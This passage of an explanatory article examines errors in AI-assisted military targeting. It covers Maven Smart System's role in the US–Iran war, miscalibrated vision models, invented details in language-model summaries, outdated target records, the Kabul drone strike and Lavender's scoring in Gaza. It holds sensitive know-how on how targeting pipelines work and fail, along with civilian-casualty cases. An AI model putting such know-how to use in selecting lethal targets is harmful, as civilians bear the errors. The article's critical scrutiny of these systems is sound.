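# AI targeting errors in war: false targets, short decision times, civilian deaths and escalation between states

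## How a target proposed by software becomes a strike

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, when, and with which weapon. People used to do nearly all of this themselves, using photographs, intercepted messages and reports from troops. Several armed forces now use software for parts of it. The software searches sensor data for things resembling military objects, ranks what it finds and presents the results to the officers who choose what to strike. The United States did this on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

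Targeting software can produce a false positive, which means it wrongly identifies a person or an object as a lawful target. For example, it might mark a fruit lorry, or a school in a building that soldiers left years ago. If civilians die because they live next door to a real ammunition store, that is not a false positive, because the attacker identified the target correctly.

Public debate often confuses decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. A decision-support system finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a person who then decides whether to attack. (CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the term more widely, for software that helps with any military decision that draws on a lot of mixed data, including ammunition resupply.) An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks a target without a person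 approving that target. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever emits a certain radar signal. An officer using decision support approves an attack on a particular shed or launcher, while an officer launching an autonomous weapon approves something more general, perhaps an area, a time limit and a class of object, and the weapon's software picks the object.

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, places three duties on whoever plans or orders an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilian objects or civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting). Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything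 feasible to check that the target is lawful and calling off the attack if it isn't.

### From a satellite picture to a damage report

In an invented case, a satellite photographs an enemy-held town every morning. One morning its pictures show four lorries beside a long shed that was empty the week before. Nobody on the attacking side knows whether the shed now holds rocket parts or apples.

Armies differ in what they do after software proposes a target, but the American procedure is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the US services, sets out a targeting cycle of six phases, which may overlap, from the commander's objectives to the assessment after the strike. The United States defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's equivalent manual, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target so much more broadly that the United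 States entered a reservation against the definition. It entered another against NATO's wording of the principle of distinction.

The first step is detection, which analysts once did by eye. Now a computer-vision model (software trained to recognise objects in pictures) draws a box round each lorry in an image, and another program may flag that the scene has changed since last week.

Intelligence analysts then have to identify the shed. They can easily see its size, shape and position in a picture, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that a target's function is often difficult to discern and has to be deduced from known facts. Software helps by pulling together older images, intercepted calls and records of who comes and goes, and a language model may translate or summarise them. The conclusion that the shed is a rocket store is still an inference, however, and correctly detecting a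 lorry in an image does little to support it.

If the analysts think the shed is worth pursuing, they nominate it for development and open an electronic folder. The folder holds the intelligence, coordinates and legal notes. Once it meets a minimum standard, the shed goes on a list of candidate targets. Software can fill in much of the folder and rank the candidates by importance.

The next step is vetting, in which agencies outside the command check the intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call it "an optional process", which the commander starts for targets that have a high risk of being wrongly described or that may have both military and civilian uses. They advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. If the agencies express doubt about a target, the commander may still attack it.

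Every candidate target must pass validation, in which a board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The board works from the target's folder, so if the folder describes a building that stores apples as one that stores rockets, the board can follow its procedure correctly and still approve the target. Staff also consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Someone has to keep the list up to date, and it covers only the places entered on it.

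Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm it would do to people and buildings nearby. Software does much of that calculation, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow commanders to decide on a strike from casualty figures alone. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander, who makes the decision. If the estimated harm exceeds set limits, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides instead.

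To get the shed approved as a target, one of the commands under the joint force commander (the officer who leads the whole operation) nominates it again, this time for a ranked list of targets to hit in the coming period. The joint force commander approves or changes the list, and orders go out to a unit. The aircrew or missile battery plans the mission and, before firing, is supposed to confirm that the target is still at the location given in the folder and is still what the folder describes.

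After the strike, analysts look at new pictures to judge whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did, what else it damaged and whether to attack again. Software can compare the pictures and draft the report. A picture of a flattened shed confirms the hit, but it may not show what the shed contained.

### When there is less time

The shed in this case was a deliberate target, which planners develop in advance and put on a list. If an aircraft instead spotted the lorries at noon, already loaded and starting their engines, they would be a dynamic target, which comes up during operations and needs a quick decision, usually within the current 24 hours and sometimes at once. The label depends on timing, not on the kind of object.

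American forces handle dynamic targets in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means confirming its identity and exact location. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, check the restrictions, choose a weapon and get approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold that dynamic targets require the same general standards of diligence as deliberate ones, but allow a less detailed description. An aircraft that carries both the sensor and the weapon may complete all six steps on its own, with much less coordination and a shorter approval. Commanders call some very important targets time-sensitive, and for these they may knowingly accept a higher risk, including to civilians.

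*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, imagines what the shortened process could look like for a person. Software links a phone to a 30-year-old man and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which is the threshold for classing someone as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms. The story is fiction by critics of these systems, so the three minutes are not a measured time, but the steps match the official ones closely enough to show where time is spent.

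Deliberate targeting is safer than dynamic targeting only if someone uses the extra time to recheck the target. A target folder can stay in a database for years while the building changes hands, which apparently happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war.

### Maven Smart System

The American decision-support system at the centre of that war is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces and first used to sort drone video with computer vision. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It relies a good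 deal on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, which are decent evidence of the system's functions but not of how often its output is right.

Maven first combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports, which were previously separate. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Many of these had their own formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts all the data on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and information about civilians in the area.

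Computer-vision models then run over the images and video and put a yellow box round anything that looks like a target. A person can confirm or reject the label. When the user selects a detection, a second program proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the second program also suggests munitions and directions of attack. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

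Large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, came later. They let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, and CSIS cites a former technology chief of the programme as saying that they can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Klare adds that commanders can ask for lists of targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) ranked by strategic importance, and that after an attack the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The model in use from late 2024 was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon because the company refused to allow some uses, including autonomous weapons, and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic by September.

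Maven ranks targets by importance and weapons by convenience, but an officer can't tell from either ranking how likely the shed is to hold rockets.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a senior Pentagon official, the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Officials also credit Maven with the pace of the Iran campaign. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials said more than 2,000 targets were identified and bombed in the first 96 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference Harper covered that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

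It is harder to establish how much Maven contributed to that pace. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how the system had performed, and the outlet could only assume that it had played a central role. All these figures are also counts of targets struck. The White House maintained that every one was a legitimate military target, while Klare notes that reporters documented wrecked civilian buildings.

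### Twenty people and two thousand

Almost every account of Maven includes the comparison that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco claims that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

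Probasco's team interviewed unnamed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She doesn't define "performance" or give the number of targets per hour or the error rate for either cell. One cell was at war, while the other was in exercises, the most realistic of which ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. Later accounts leave out some of these details. CSET wrote in 2026 that the corps had done with 20 people what "had required" 2,000, and CSIS quotes the original passage as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Both repeat the same finding, which is reasonable evidence that the software saves a great deal of labour in moving a target through the process but isn't evidence either way on whether the targets were real.

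Probasco also reports that army leaders next hoped to have units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the decisions evenly and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The military case for speed

Officers who want faster targeting usually argue first from the amount of data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone video was never watched. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data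 and 3 per cent analysing it. On this view, the slow process was no more careful, because it left most of the evidence unexamined.

They also argue that many targets can be identified only briefly. A mobile missile launcher may be recognizable for a few minutes and then look like any other vehicle, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff count targets that are both fleeting and critical among the hardest problems a force has. Delay can also kill people if the launcher fires first. The enemy is making decisions too. According to Probasco, the Pentagon memo that set up Project Maven in 2017 referred to keeping an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that the tools let commanders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". He has also said that humans will always make the final decision on what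 to shoot. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley sums up the aim as making "better decisions faster with data".

A Pentagon manual warns, in bold type, that carelessness in developing targets can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

The argument from data is the most persuasive of these, but it supports only faster gathering and sorting. If software frees up most of Cukor's 97 per cent, a command can use those hours to look more closely at each shed or to look at more sheds. The public figures for Iran show a great many targets but not how long anyone looked at each.

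## How software names a target that is not one

A false target can start with a small mistake. A program mislabels a picture, rates a man by the people he phones, or adds a detail nobody reported to a summary. The software may also work correctly on a record that is years out of date, or people may watch an innocent man all day and mistake him for an attacker. Each of these errors leaves some trace in the target's folder, and a reviewer who knows how the error happens is more likely to find it.

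### Pictures unlike the training pictures

A model that draws boxes round lorries learned from many pictures in which people had marked the lorries, and it picked up whatever patterns of light and shape went with that label. If the pictures all showed a desert from above at midday, the model may rely partly on pale ground and hard shadows, and snow removes both. A camouflage net or a view from the side can also remove patterns the model relies on.

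The model also attaches a score to each label, often a percentage, and it is easy to take 90 per cent to mean that nine such labels in ten are right. In a common design, the model computes a raw number z for each class of object it knows and converts the numbers like this:

p(class i) = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

Suppose a model can label objects only as launchers, lorries or tanks, and its camera passes over a trailer loaded with drainpipes. The raw numbers for the three classes are 5, 2 and 1, which the formula turns into about 94 per cent for "launcher", with the rest split between the other two. The percentages have to add up to 100, and there is no class for drainpipes, so the 94 per cent means only that the trailer looks more like a launcher than like a lorry or a tank. Finding out how often such labels are right requires running the model on the kind of pictures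 it will be used on and counting the correct labels. Engineers call the model calibrated if its percentages match how often it was right.

In 2021 the US Air Force had an experimental targeting program whose confidence was badly calibrated. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One report, gives the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. With this data, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. An officer who relied on that confidence would have expected about 10 mistakes in 100 labels, but the program would have made about 75.

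Simpson blamed the training data, but didn't say how many images were involved. The 25 per cent figure comes from one experimental program five years ago and is out of date, but the problem with training data is harder to fix. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls such programs brittle, meaning they fail outside a narrow set of conditions. Car companies can photograph pedestrians from every side in all weathers, but an air force can't do that with Russian or Chinese missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones.

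The figures for Maven are old too. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Maven's first product went to the Middle East in December 2017 and, a week into its trials, identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data, which Military Times has since repeated, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The 2017 figure covers one kind of drone video in one region, so the two figures for Maven don't show that its accuracy declined.

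A figure of 60 per cent can also mix two kinds of mistake. The software may miss a tank that is there, or it may call a tractor a tank. Only the second is a false positive, and the published number doesn't separate them. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. These misses are a serious problem for his customers, but they don't in themselves endanger civilians.

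Newer accuracy figures are scarce. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the army exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no figure. Bateman and Manson (2026) describe how such an improvement can happen in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a recorded conversation about Manson's book on Maven. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models used by a US targeting cell in Europe had not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The staff gathered more satellite pictures, pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight on the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to find things. Manson also reports that target recognition on board drones had still not succeeded by March 2026, although it could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

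A model can be retrained quickly when the enemy supplies many examples, but in the first days of a campaign it may face conditions unlike any in its training data. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data gathered in one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

A reviewer can check for this using the target folder, which should record the picture's sensor, viewing angle, season and weather. The reviewer can then ask under what conditions the model was last tested. If nobody knows, there is little reason to trust the percentage on the screen. Other warning signs are a video label that comes and goes while the object sits still, and a radar image that doesn't confirm what the camera shows.

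### Scores for people

A photograph can't show that someone belongs to an armed group, so a program that rates people has to use proxies, which are easier to record and tend to go with membership, such as phone calls, online contacts and movements. Its developers give it records of people they believe are members and people they believe are not, and the program looks for differences between the two groups. Airwars mentions decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they made more than five calls to known members in two weeks or were seen near the base, and random forests, which take a vote among many such trees.

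The result measures how closely someone resembles the people already on the list. A member's brother resembles them, and so may the doctor who treats them or the man who repairs the pump at their base. If the list includes clerks and people who left years ago, the program learns to look for people like them too.

In the Airwars story, the software scores an invented man at seven out of ten. About 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook contacts belong to the opposing army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near one of its bases three times. A single fact, such as a brother who serves at the base, could account for all of this evidence.

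Suppose that heavy contact online, frequent calls and trips past the base are each three times as common among members as among other people. An analyst who treats them as independent clues multiplies the three ratios and concludes that the combination is 27 times as common among members. If all three come from having a brother in the army, they amount to one clue, and the right figure is nearer three. A good model can learn that such signs occur together, but someone with three minutes to read down a list may not notice.

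The name on the file may also be wrong. In the story, the software takes the name from the phone company's registration data, and the person who registered a phone isn't always the person carrying it.

Human Rights Watch has documented four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and says they relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations". It lists Israel's Lavender among the systems that classify people. The organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting, so it is hardly neutral, but the problem with proxies comes from the way anyone has to build such a score, whatever the organisation thinks of Israel.

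A folder built this way tends to list whom the man knows and where he has been, but not what he did. A reviewer can usefully ask which item would be missing if he were only a relative or a tradesman. It also matters how far above the threshold he scored, because the man in the story only just reached it.

### Details that a language model made up

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far and the patterns in the text it learned from. When an analyst asks it to summarise a report, the likely words are usually right if the report covers the point. If the report leaves out a detail, the model may invent one that fits. For example, an informant may report that four lorries unloaded boxes at a shed at night. The model's summary could say that they unloaded rocket motors, a fabricated detail that reads just as well as the original, and perhaps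 better, because military reports are often about such things.

A language model's false sentences can be as fluent as its true ones, because it produces both by the same procedure. Readers therefore can't tell from the fluency of the text when the evidence is weak, as they often can from a poor photograph or from an analyst's use of "possibly". A model can also write "possibly", but it generates that word in the same way as any other, so the word is a poor guide to how likely the sentence is to be wrong. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe these models as optimised for fluency and pattern completion, and unsuited to validating facts.

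The clearest known case involves translation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which produced the story of the seven-out-of-ten man with Airwars, cites an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic messages. Software mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people went on a target list as a result, though someone caught the mistake. Mistranslating a real word is a lesser fault than inventing one, but both are equally hard to spot for anyone who reads only the translation. In the Airwars story, similarly, a translated text containing "launching soon" sets off an emergency procedure while the duty translator is unavailable and the analyst can see the original but can't read it.

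TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that AI produced fabrications in the US Air Force's targeting trials. Plans can have the same fault. In a 2025 exercise that Breaking Defense covered, staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of those ten would not have worked, so somebody still had to check them.

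Manson says that these models tend to agree with whoever is asking, so "what shows that this shed is a rocket store?" is a worse question than "what is in this shed?" Developers can make a model check its answer before showing it, but she leaves open how widely military systems use such safeguards.

Public accounts disagree about how close language models come to choosing targets. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of roughly 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of a recent operation. Bateman and Manson say the language models sped up the steps towards a decision but did not find targets in the images. Even in that smaller role, a model can do harm if it makes something up, because its summary may be the only thing a busy officer reads.

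Checking a model's summary for invented details is tedious. The reviewer has to look for each precise detail, such as a name, a date or a type of weapon, in the original report. Any detail missing from the report is suspect. A reference isn't enough to support it, because models can invent references too, so someone has to open the cited document.

### Records that were true once

Targeting software can work correctly and still name a school as a target if its data are out of date. Suppose a database lists a building as a military headquarters, but the staff moved out nine years ago and the building is now a school. A program could correctly find the entry, rank it above less important targets and match a missile to the distance. New satellite pictures may not reveal the error, because the roof looks the same. The Minab strike apparently began with an outdated record like this.

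Target records go out of date quickly, and the only way to correct them is to check the targets again. If 3 per cent of the buildings in a database changed use each year (an invented rate), about 11 per cent of the entries would be wrong after four years and 26 per cent after ten. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the US forces' information on targets. He says in a documentary that internal rules required a fresh validation every three to five years and that analysts routinely warned their superiors about records that had gone years without one. This is one former employee's account, and the two lawyers qualify it with "if accurate".

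Woodcock and Dorsey argue that blaming or clearing the algorithm misses the point, because AI can make a bad record more dangerous without having created it. It moves the record to a decision quickly and removes the delays in which someone might have had doubts. That is plausible, since an analyst who had to fetch the file by hand would at least have handled it. But Woodcock and Dorsey don't show how often people caught stale entries when the work was slower, so it is hard to say how much safety the delay provided.

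This is probably the easiest of the errors for a reviewer to find. The folder needs to show when somebody last observed how the building was used. Other dates can mislead, because a file may include a photograph from last week and an edit from last month but still describe the building as it was in 2014.

### Ordinary conduct taken for a threat

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer for a California-based aid group. The case shows in unusual detail how observers can mistake an ordinary working day for preparations for an attack.

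Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and more than 100 civilians at the airport, where American forces were evacuating people. In the 36 hours before the strike, US forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, according to General Kenneth McKenzie's briefing for U.S. Central Command (2021). Some of the reports agreed and others conflicted. A white Corolla came up repeatedly, as did a compound that planners from the Islamic State's Afghan branch were believed to use. US forces watched the compound with as many as six drones that morning, and a white Corolla arrived at 8:52.

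The drones followed the car for eight hours. The men in it collected a bag, picked up a passenger and drove to a building that was in fact an aid group's office. At 11:19 they unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, a report came in that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot again, with objects the watchers took for explosives. The driver dropped off his passengers one by one and at 4:51 backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, where the missile hit the car two minutes later.

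The New York Times later sued for and obtained 66 pages of the military's investigation, which showed the reasoning behind the strike. Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that analysts judged a package to be explosives from its "careful handling and size". They thought the car's "erratic route" fitted the group's instructions for avoiding cameras. When a man shut the gate behind the car, one official thought he was part of the plot. Ahmadi had been fetching his employer's laptop, giving colleagues lifts and filling canisters with water for his family. The first stop, which had seemed suspicious, was his boss's home. The next day, somebody fired rockets at the airport from about 200 metres from that home, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota.

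People made this error. McKenzie attributed the decision to how the strike team interpreted what the car and its occupants were doing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias (fitting new information to an existing belief), mistakes in execution and poor communication. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling it "an aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. Neither man blamed a recognition program or a score.

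It is still relevant here because software would have faced the same problem. A camera can show a man lifting a container into a car but not what is inside the container, and a model that correctly labels the man and the container doesn't identify the contents either. An anomaly detector, which flags departures from a usual pattern, might well have marked the route as unusual, and a person would then have had to explain why.

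McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", and later in the same briefing that his forces had no time to establish a pattern of life, meaning a picture of someone's normal habits. Both can be true. Eight hours is a long time, but the watchers spent it on evidence that could hardly have told them they were wrong. Probability theory has a rule for this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if attacker) / P(evidence if aid worker)

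An aid worker in a city short of water is at least as likely as a bomber to load containers into a car. The fraction is then about one or lower, so the odds that the driver is a bomber don't rise, however many containers go in. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* describes a common car, a bag changing hands and some water bottles as too unremarkable to confirm anything. Said told Stars and Stripes (2021) that one could read the same intelligence as benign, although he thought the team's conclusion "not unreasonable" given what it had.

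A large fireball followed the missile, and officials took it as confirmation that there were explosives. Later analysis found that gas from a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

A reviewer of a case like this can ask, for each observation, what an innocent person would have done differently. If the answer is nothing, the file contains only a suspicion, described at length. Said recommended that strike cells adopt procedures for asking what else they could be seeing, and proposed a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Such a group could have picked up on the words "bags" and "jugs", which were in the record by late morning.

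### How doubt gets lost between linked tools

In practice, one tool's output becomes the next tool's input. Airwars's partner Khlaaf describes military AI as a series of algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws.

In the shed example, a vision model gives two vehicles a score of 0.7 for "military lorry". The threshold is 0.6, so the map shows two military lorries, and the score remains only in a log. A language model then reads the map data and writes that two military vehicles were at the site. A ranking program uses that sentence to classify the shed as an active military site and moves it up the list. No step failed in the ordinary sense, but the shed is now listed as a military site with no record on the list that the vehicles were only "probably" military lorries.

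If a conclusion needs five steps to be right, and each is right 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, all five are right 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. An early mistake can cause a later one, but a later tool with fresh evidence can also expose an early mistake. The officer at the end may not see this combined uncertainty, only a single label with no number or the score of the last step.

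Maven can link tools in this way. CSIS describes examples that Palantir published in March 2026. In one, Maven took in detections from an outside company's AI system and passed them to software agents built on language models. In another, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. CSIS doesn't say whether the original scores were passed along with the detections. CSIS concludes from the human check on labels that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Checking labels against pictures safeguards the first step, but it can't catch a fault in the summary the agent produces afterwards.

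Human Rights Watch makes the general point that unreliable inferences can be invisible both to the person using them and in later reports. A user may be unable to trace an output for several reasons. For example, the model may leave no readable reasoning, the maker may keep the details secret, or there may be no record of what data went in. The sensors, classifiers and screens in the chain may also interact in ways that nobody can see by looking at one of them.

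Linked tools can also make one observation look like several. The map shows military lorries, the summary mentions military vehicles and the ranking lists an active military site. A tired reader may count these as three sources that agree, though all three come from the same two boxes in one picture. A reviewer can guard against this by tracing each statement to the original image, message or report and counting only the originals. In this example, the reviewer would find one photograph, which is one piece of evidence with a score of 0.7.

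### The reply that people make the same mistakes

Defenders of the software can accept most of this and still point out that people make mistakes too. The human analysts who beat Maven scored 84 per cent, so they were wrong about one time in six. In the early drone programme, Manson says, five people might watch one video feed all day and miss a lot. When the military tried Maven's software in Afghanistan, it began to detect people whom the human screeners had not seen. Responding to a New York Times study of civilian deaths in earlier American air strikes, Central Command's spokesman attributed such mistakes to "incomplete information or misinterpretation" and said they happen even with the best technology.

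The Kabul strike supports the reply better than most cases do. Said found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the missile struck, but he told Stars and Stripes that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking hard. Software can search every part of every frame for people without fatigue, so it might have detected the child, though it might also have missed a small, half-hidden figure, as the strike cell did.

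Software can also help with outdated records. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This would be inexpensive, and computers are good at comparing long lists. It would catch a school that appears on the map, but not a family that recently moved into an empty barracks.

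Woodcock and Dorsey answer that comparing error rates is the wrong test, because people and software now produce each decision together. An officer who sees a confident label looks at the picture differently. This seems right, but a warning also changes how the officer looks at it. A stronger reason for caution is that software repeats its errors. An analyst who mistakes drainpipes for a launcher is wrong about one trailer, and a colleague may disagree, but every copy of a model with the same weakness is wrong about similar trailers everywhere.

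Much then depends on whether the operators know enough to disagree with the software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official, Cropsey, favours keeping each use narrow, so that operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the answer should look like and can second-guess it. That works when the software draws a box round a lorry, because the officer can look at the lorry, but it is harder when the software produces a ranked list from 179 sources.

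## Working out how many proposed targets are false

An officer who receives a ranked list of a thousand names can estimate how many are wrong by using two figures about the software and one about the population it searched, but not by reading the list alone.

In this invented example, a region has 1,000,000 people, and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, are fighters. That 2 per cent is the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. The software scores everyone and flags those above a threshold. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters (its sensitivity), which puts 18,000 fighters on the target list. It also flags 1 per cent of the 980,000 people who aren't fighters (its false-positive rate), which adds 9,800 names.

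The list now has 27,800 names, of which 9,800, or 35 per cent, are false. That 35 per cent is the false discovery rate. With b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate, the formula is:

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / (s × b + f(1 − b))

A 1 per cent false-positive rate means that the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the people who aren't fighters, not that 1 per cent of the names it flags are wrong. The share of wrong names is much higher, because there are 49 non-fighters for every fighter. The maker could also truthfully advertise that the software classifies 98.8 per cent of people correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 98 per cent correctly.

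If engineers cut the false-positive rate to 0.2 per cent, the software wrongly flags 1,960 people, and about 10 per cent of the targets on its list are still false.

The base rate matters just as much, and in a war it is usually a guess. If only 1 per cent of the million were fighters, the original software would flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 other people, so more than half the list would be false. A command can raise the base rate by searching a smaller group, such as men filmed at a military base. That helps, but the false-positive rate will probably rise too, because the group will include civilians such as fighters' brothers and repairmen.

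### Lowering the threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold. In the same invented region, three settings might give these results:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 980 | 8% |
| 80 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| 70 | 19,400 | 49,000 | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 40,600 names, of which only 1,400 are fighters. So about 97 per cent of the added names are false, a much higher share than in the whole list. An army that has already attacked the people with the highest scores and wants more targets will be choosing from these added names.

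### How Lavender scored people

The best-known error rate for a real target list is the 10 per cent reported for Lavender, a program Israel used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The figure comes from an investigation by the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

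The program learned the characteristics of known operatives and looked for them in everyone else. Human Rights Watch (2024) identifies the probable method as positive unlabeled learning. Most classifiers learn from confirmed examples of both groups, but this method needs confirmed examples of only one, along with a large pool of people whose status nobody has established. Human Rights Watch bases this on a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and believes that the tool he described was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The statistical method is respectable, so Human Rights Watch's claim that the process rests largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" seems too strong. But the pool contains no confirmed civilians, so the developers have to check people separately to count how many civilians the program wrongly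 flags.

A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, lists some of the things that raised a person's score: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and being named in Hamas files. Displaced civilians also change addresses and phone numbers.

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One senior officer, whom the investigation calls B., said the number changed all the time because it depended on the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. On days with too few targets, he said, the officers attacked at a lower threshold, and superiors shouted at them for more. When the army used a broader definition, the program began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

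The 37,000 figure covers everyone marked, whether or not they were attacked. The officers put the approval for sweeping use of the list about two weeks into the war, but one of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. This makes it hard to tell how many strikes relied on the list after the approval.

### The checks and the permitted deaths

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and analysts built the case against each one individually. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. Analysts then checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. From then on, according to the officers, nobody had to look at the intelligence behind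 a junior militant's rating.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings had no women, so any woman on the list was there by mistake. This check catches a false target only if the person is a woman. If two of every ten false names belonged to women, it would miss the other eight.

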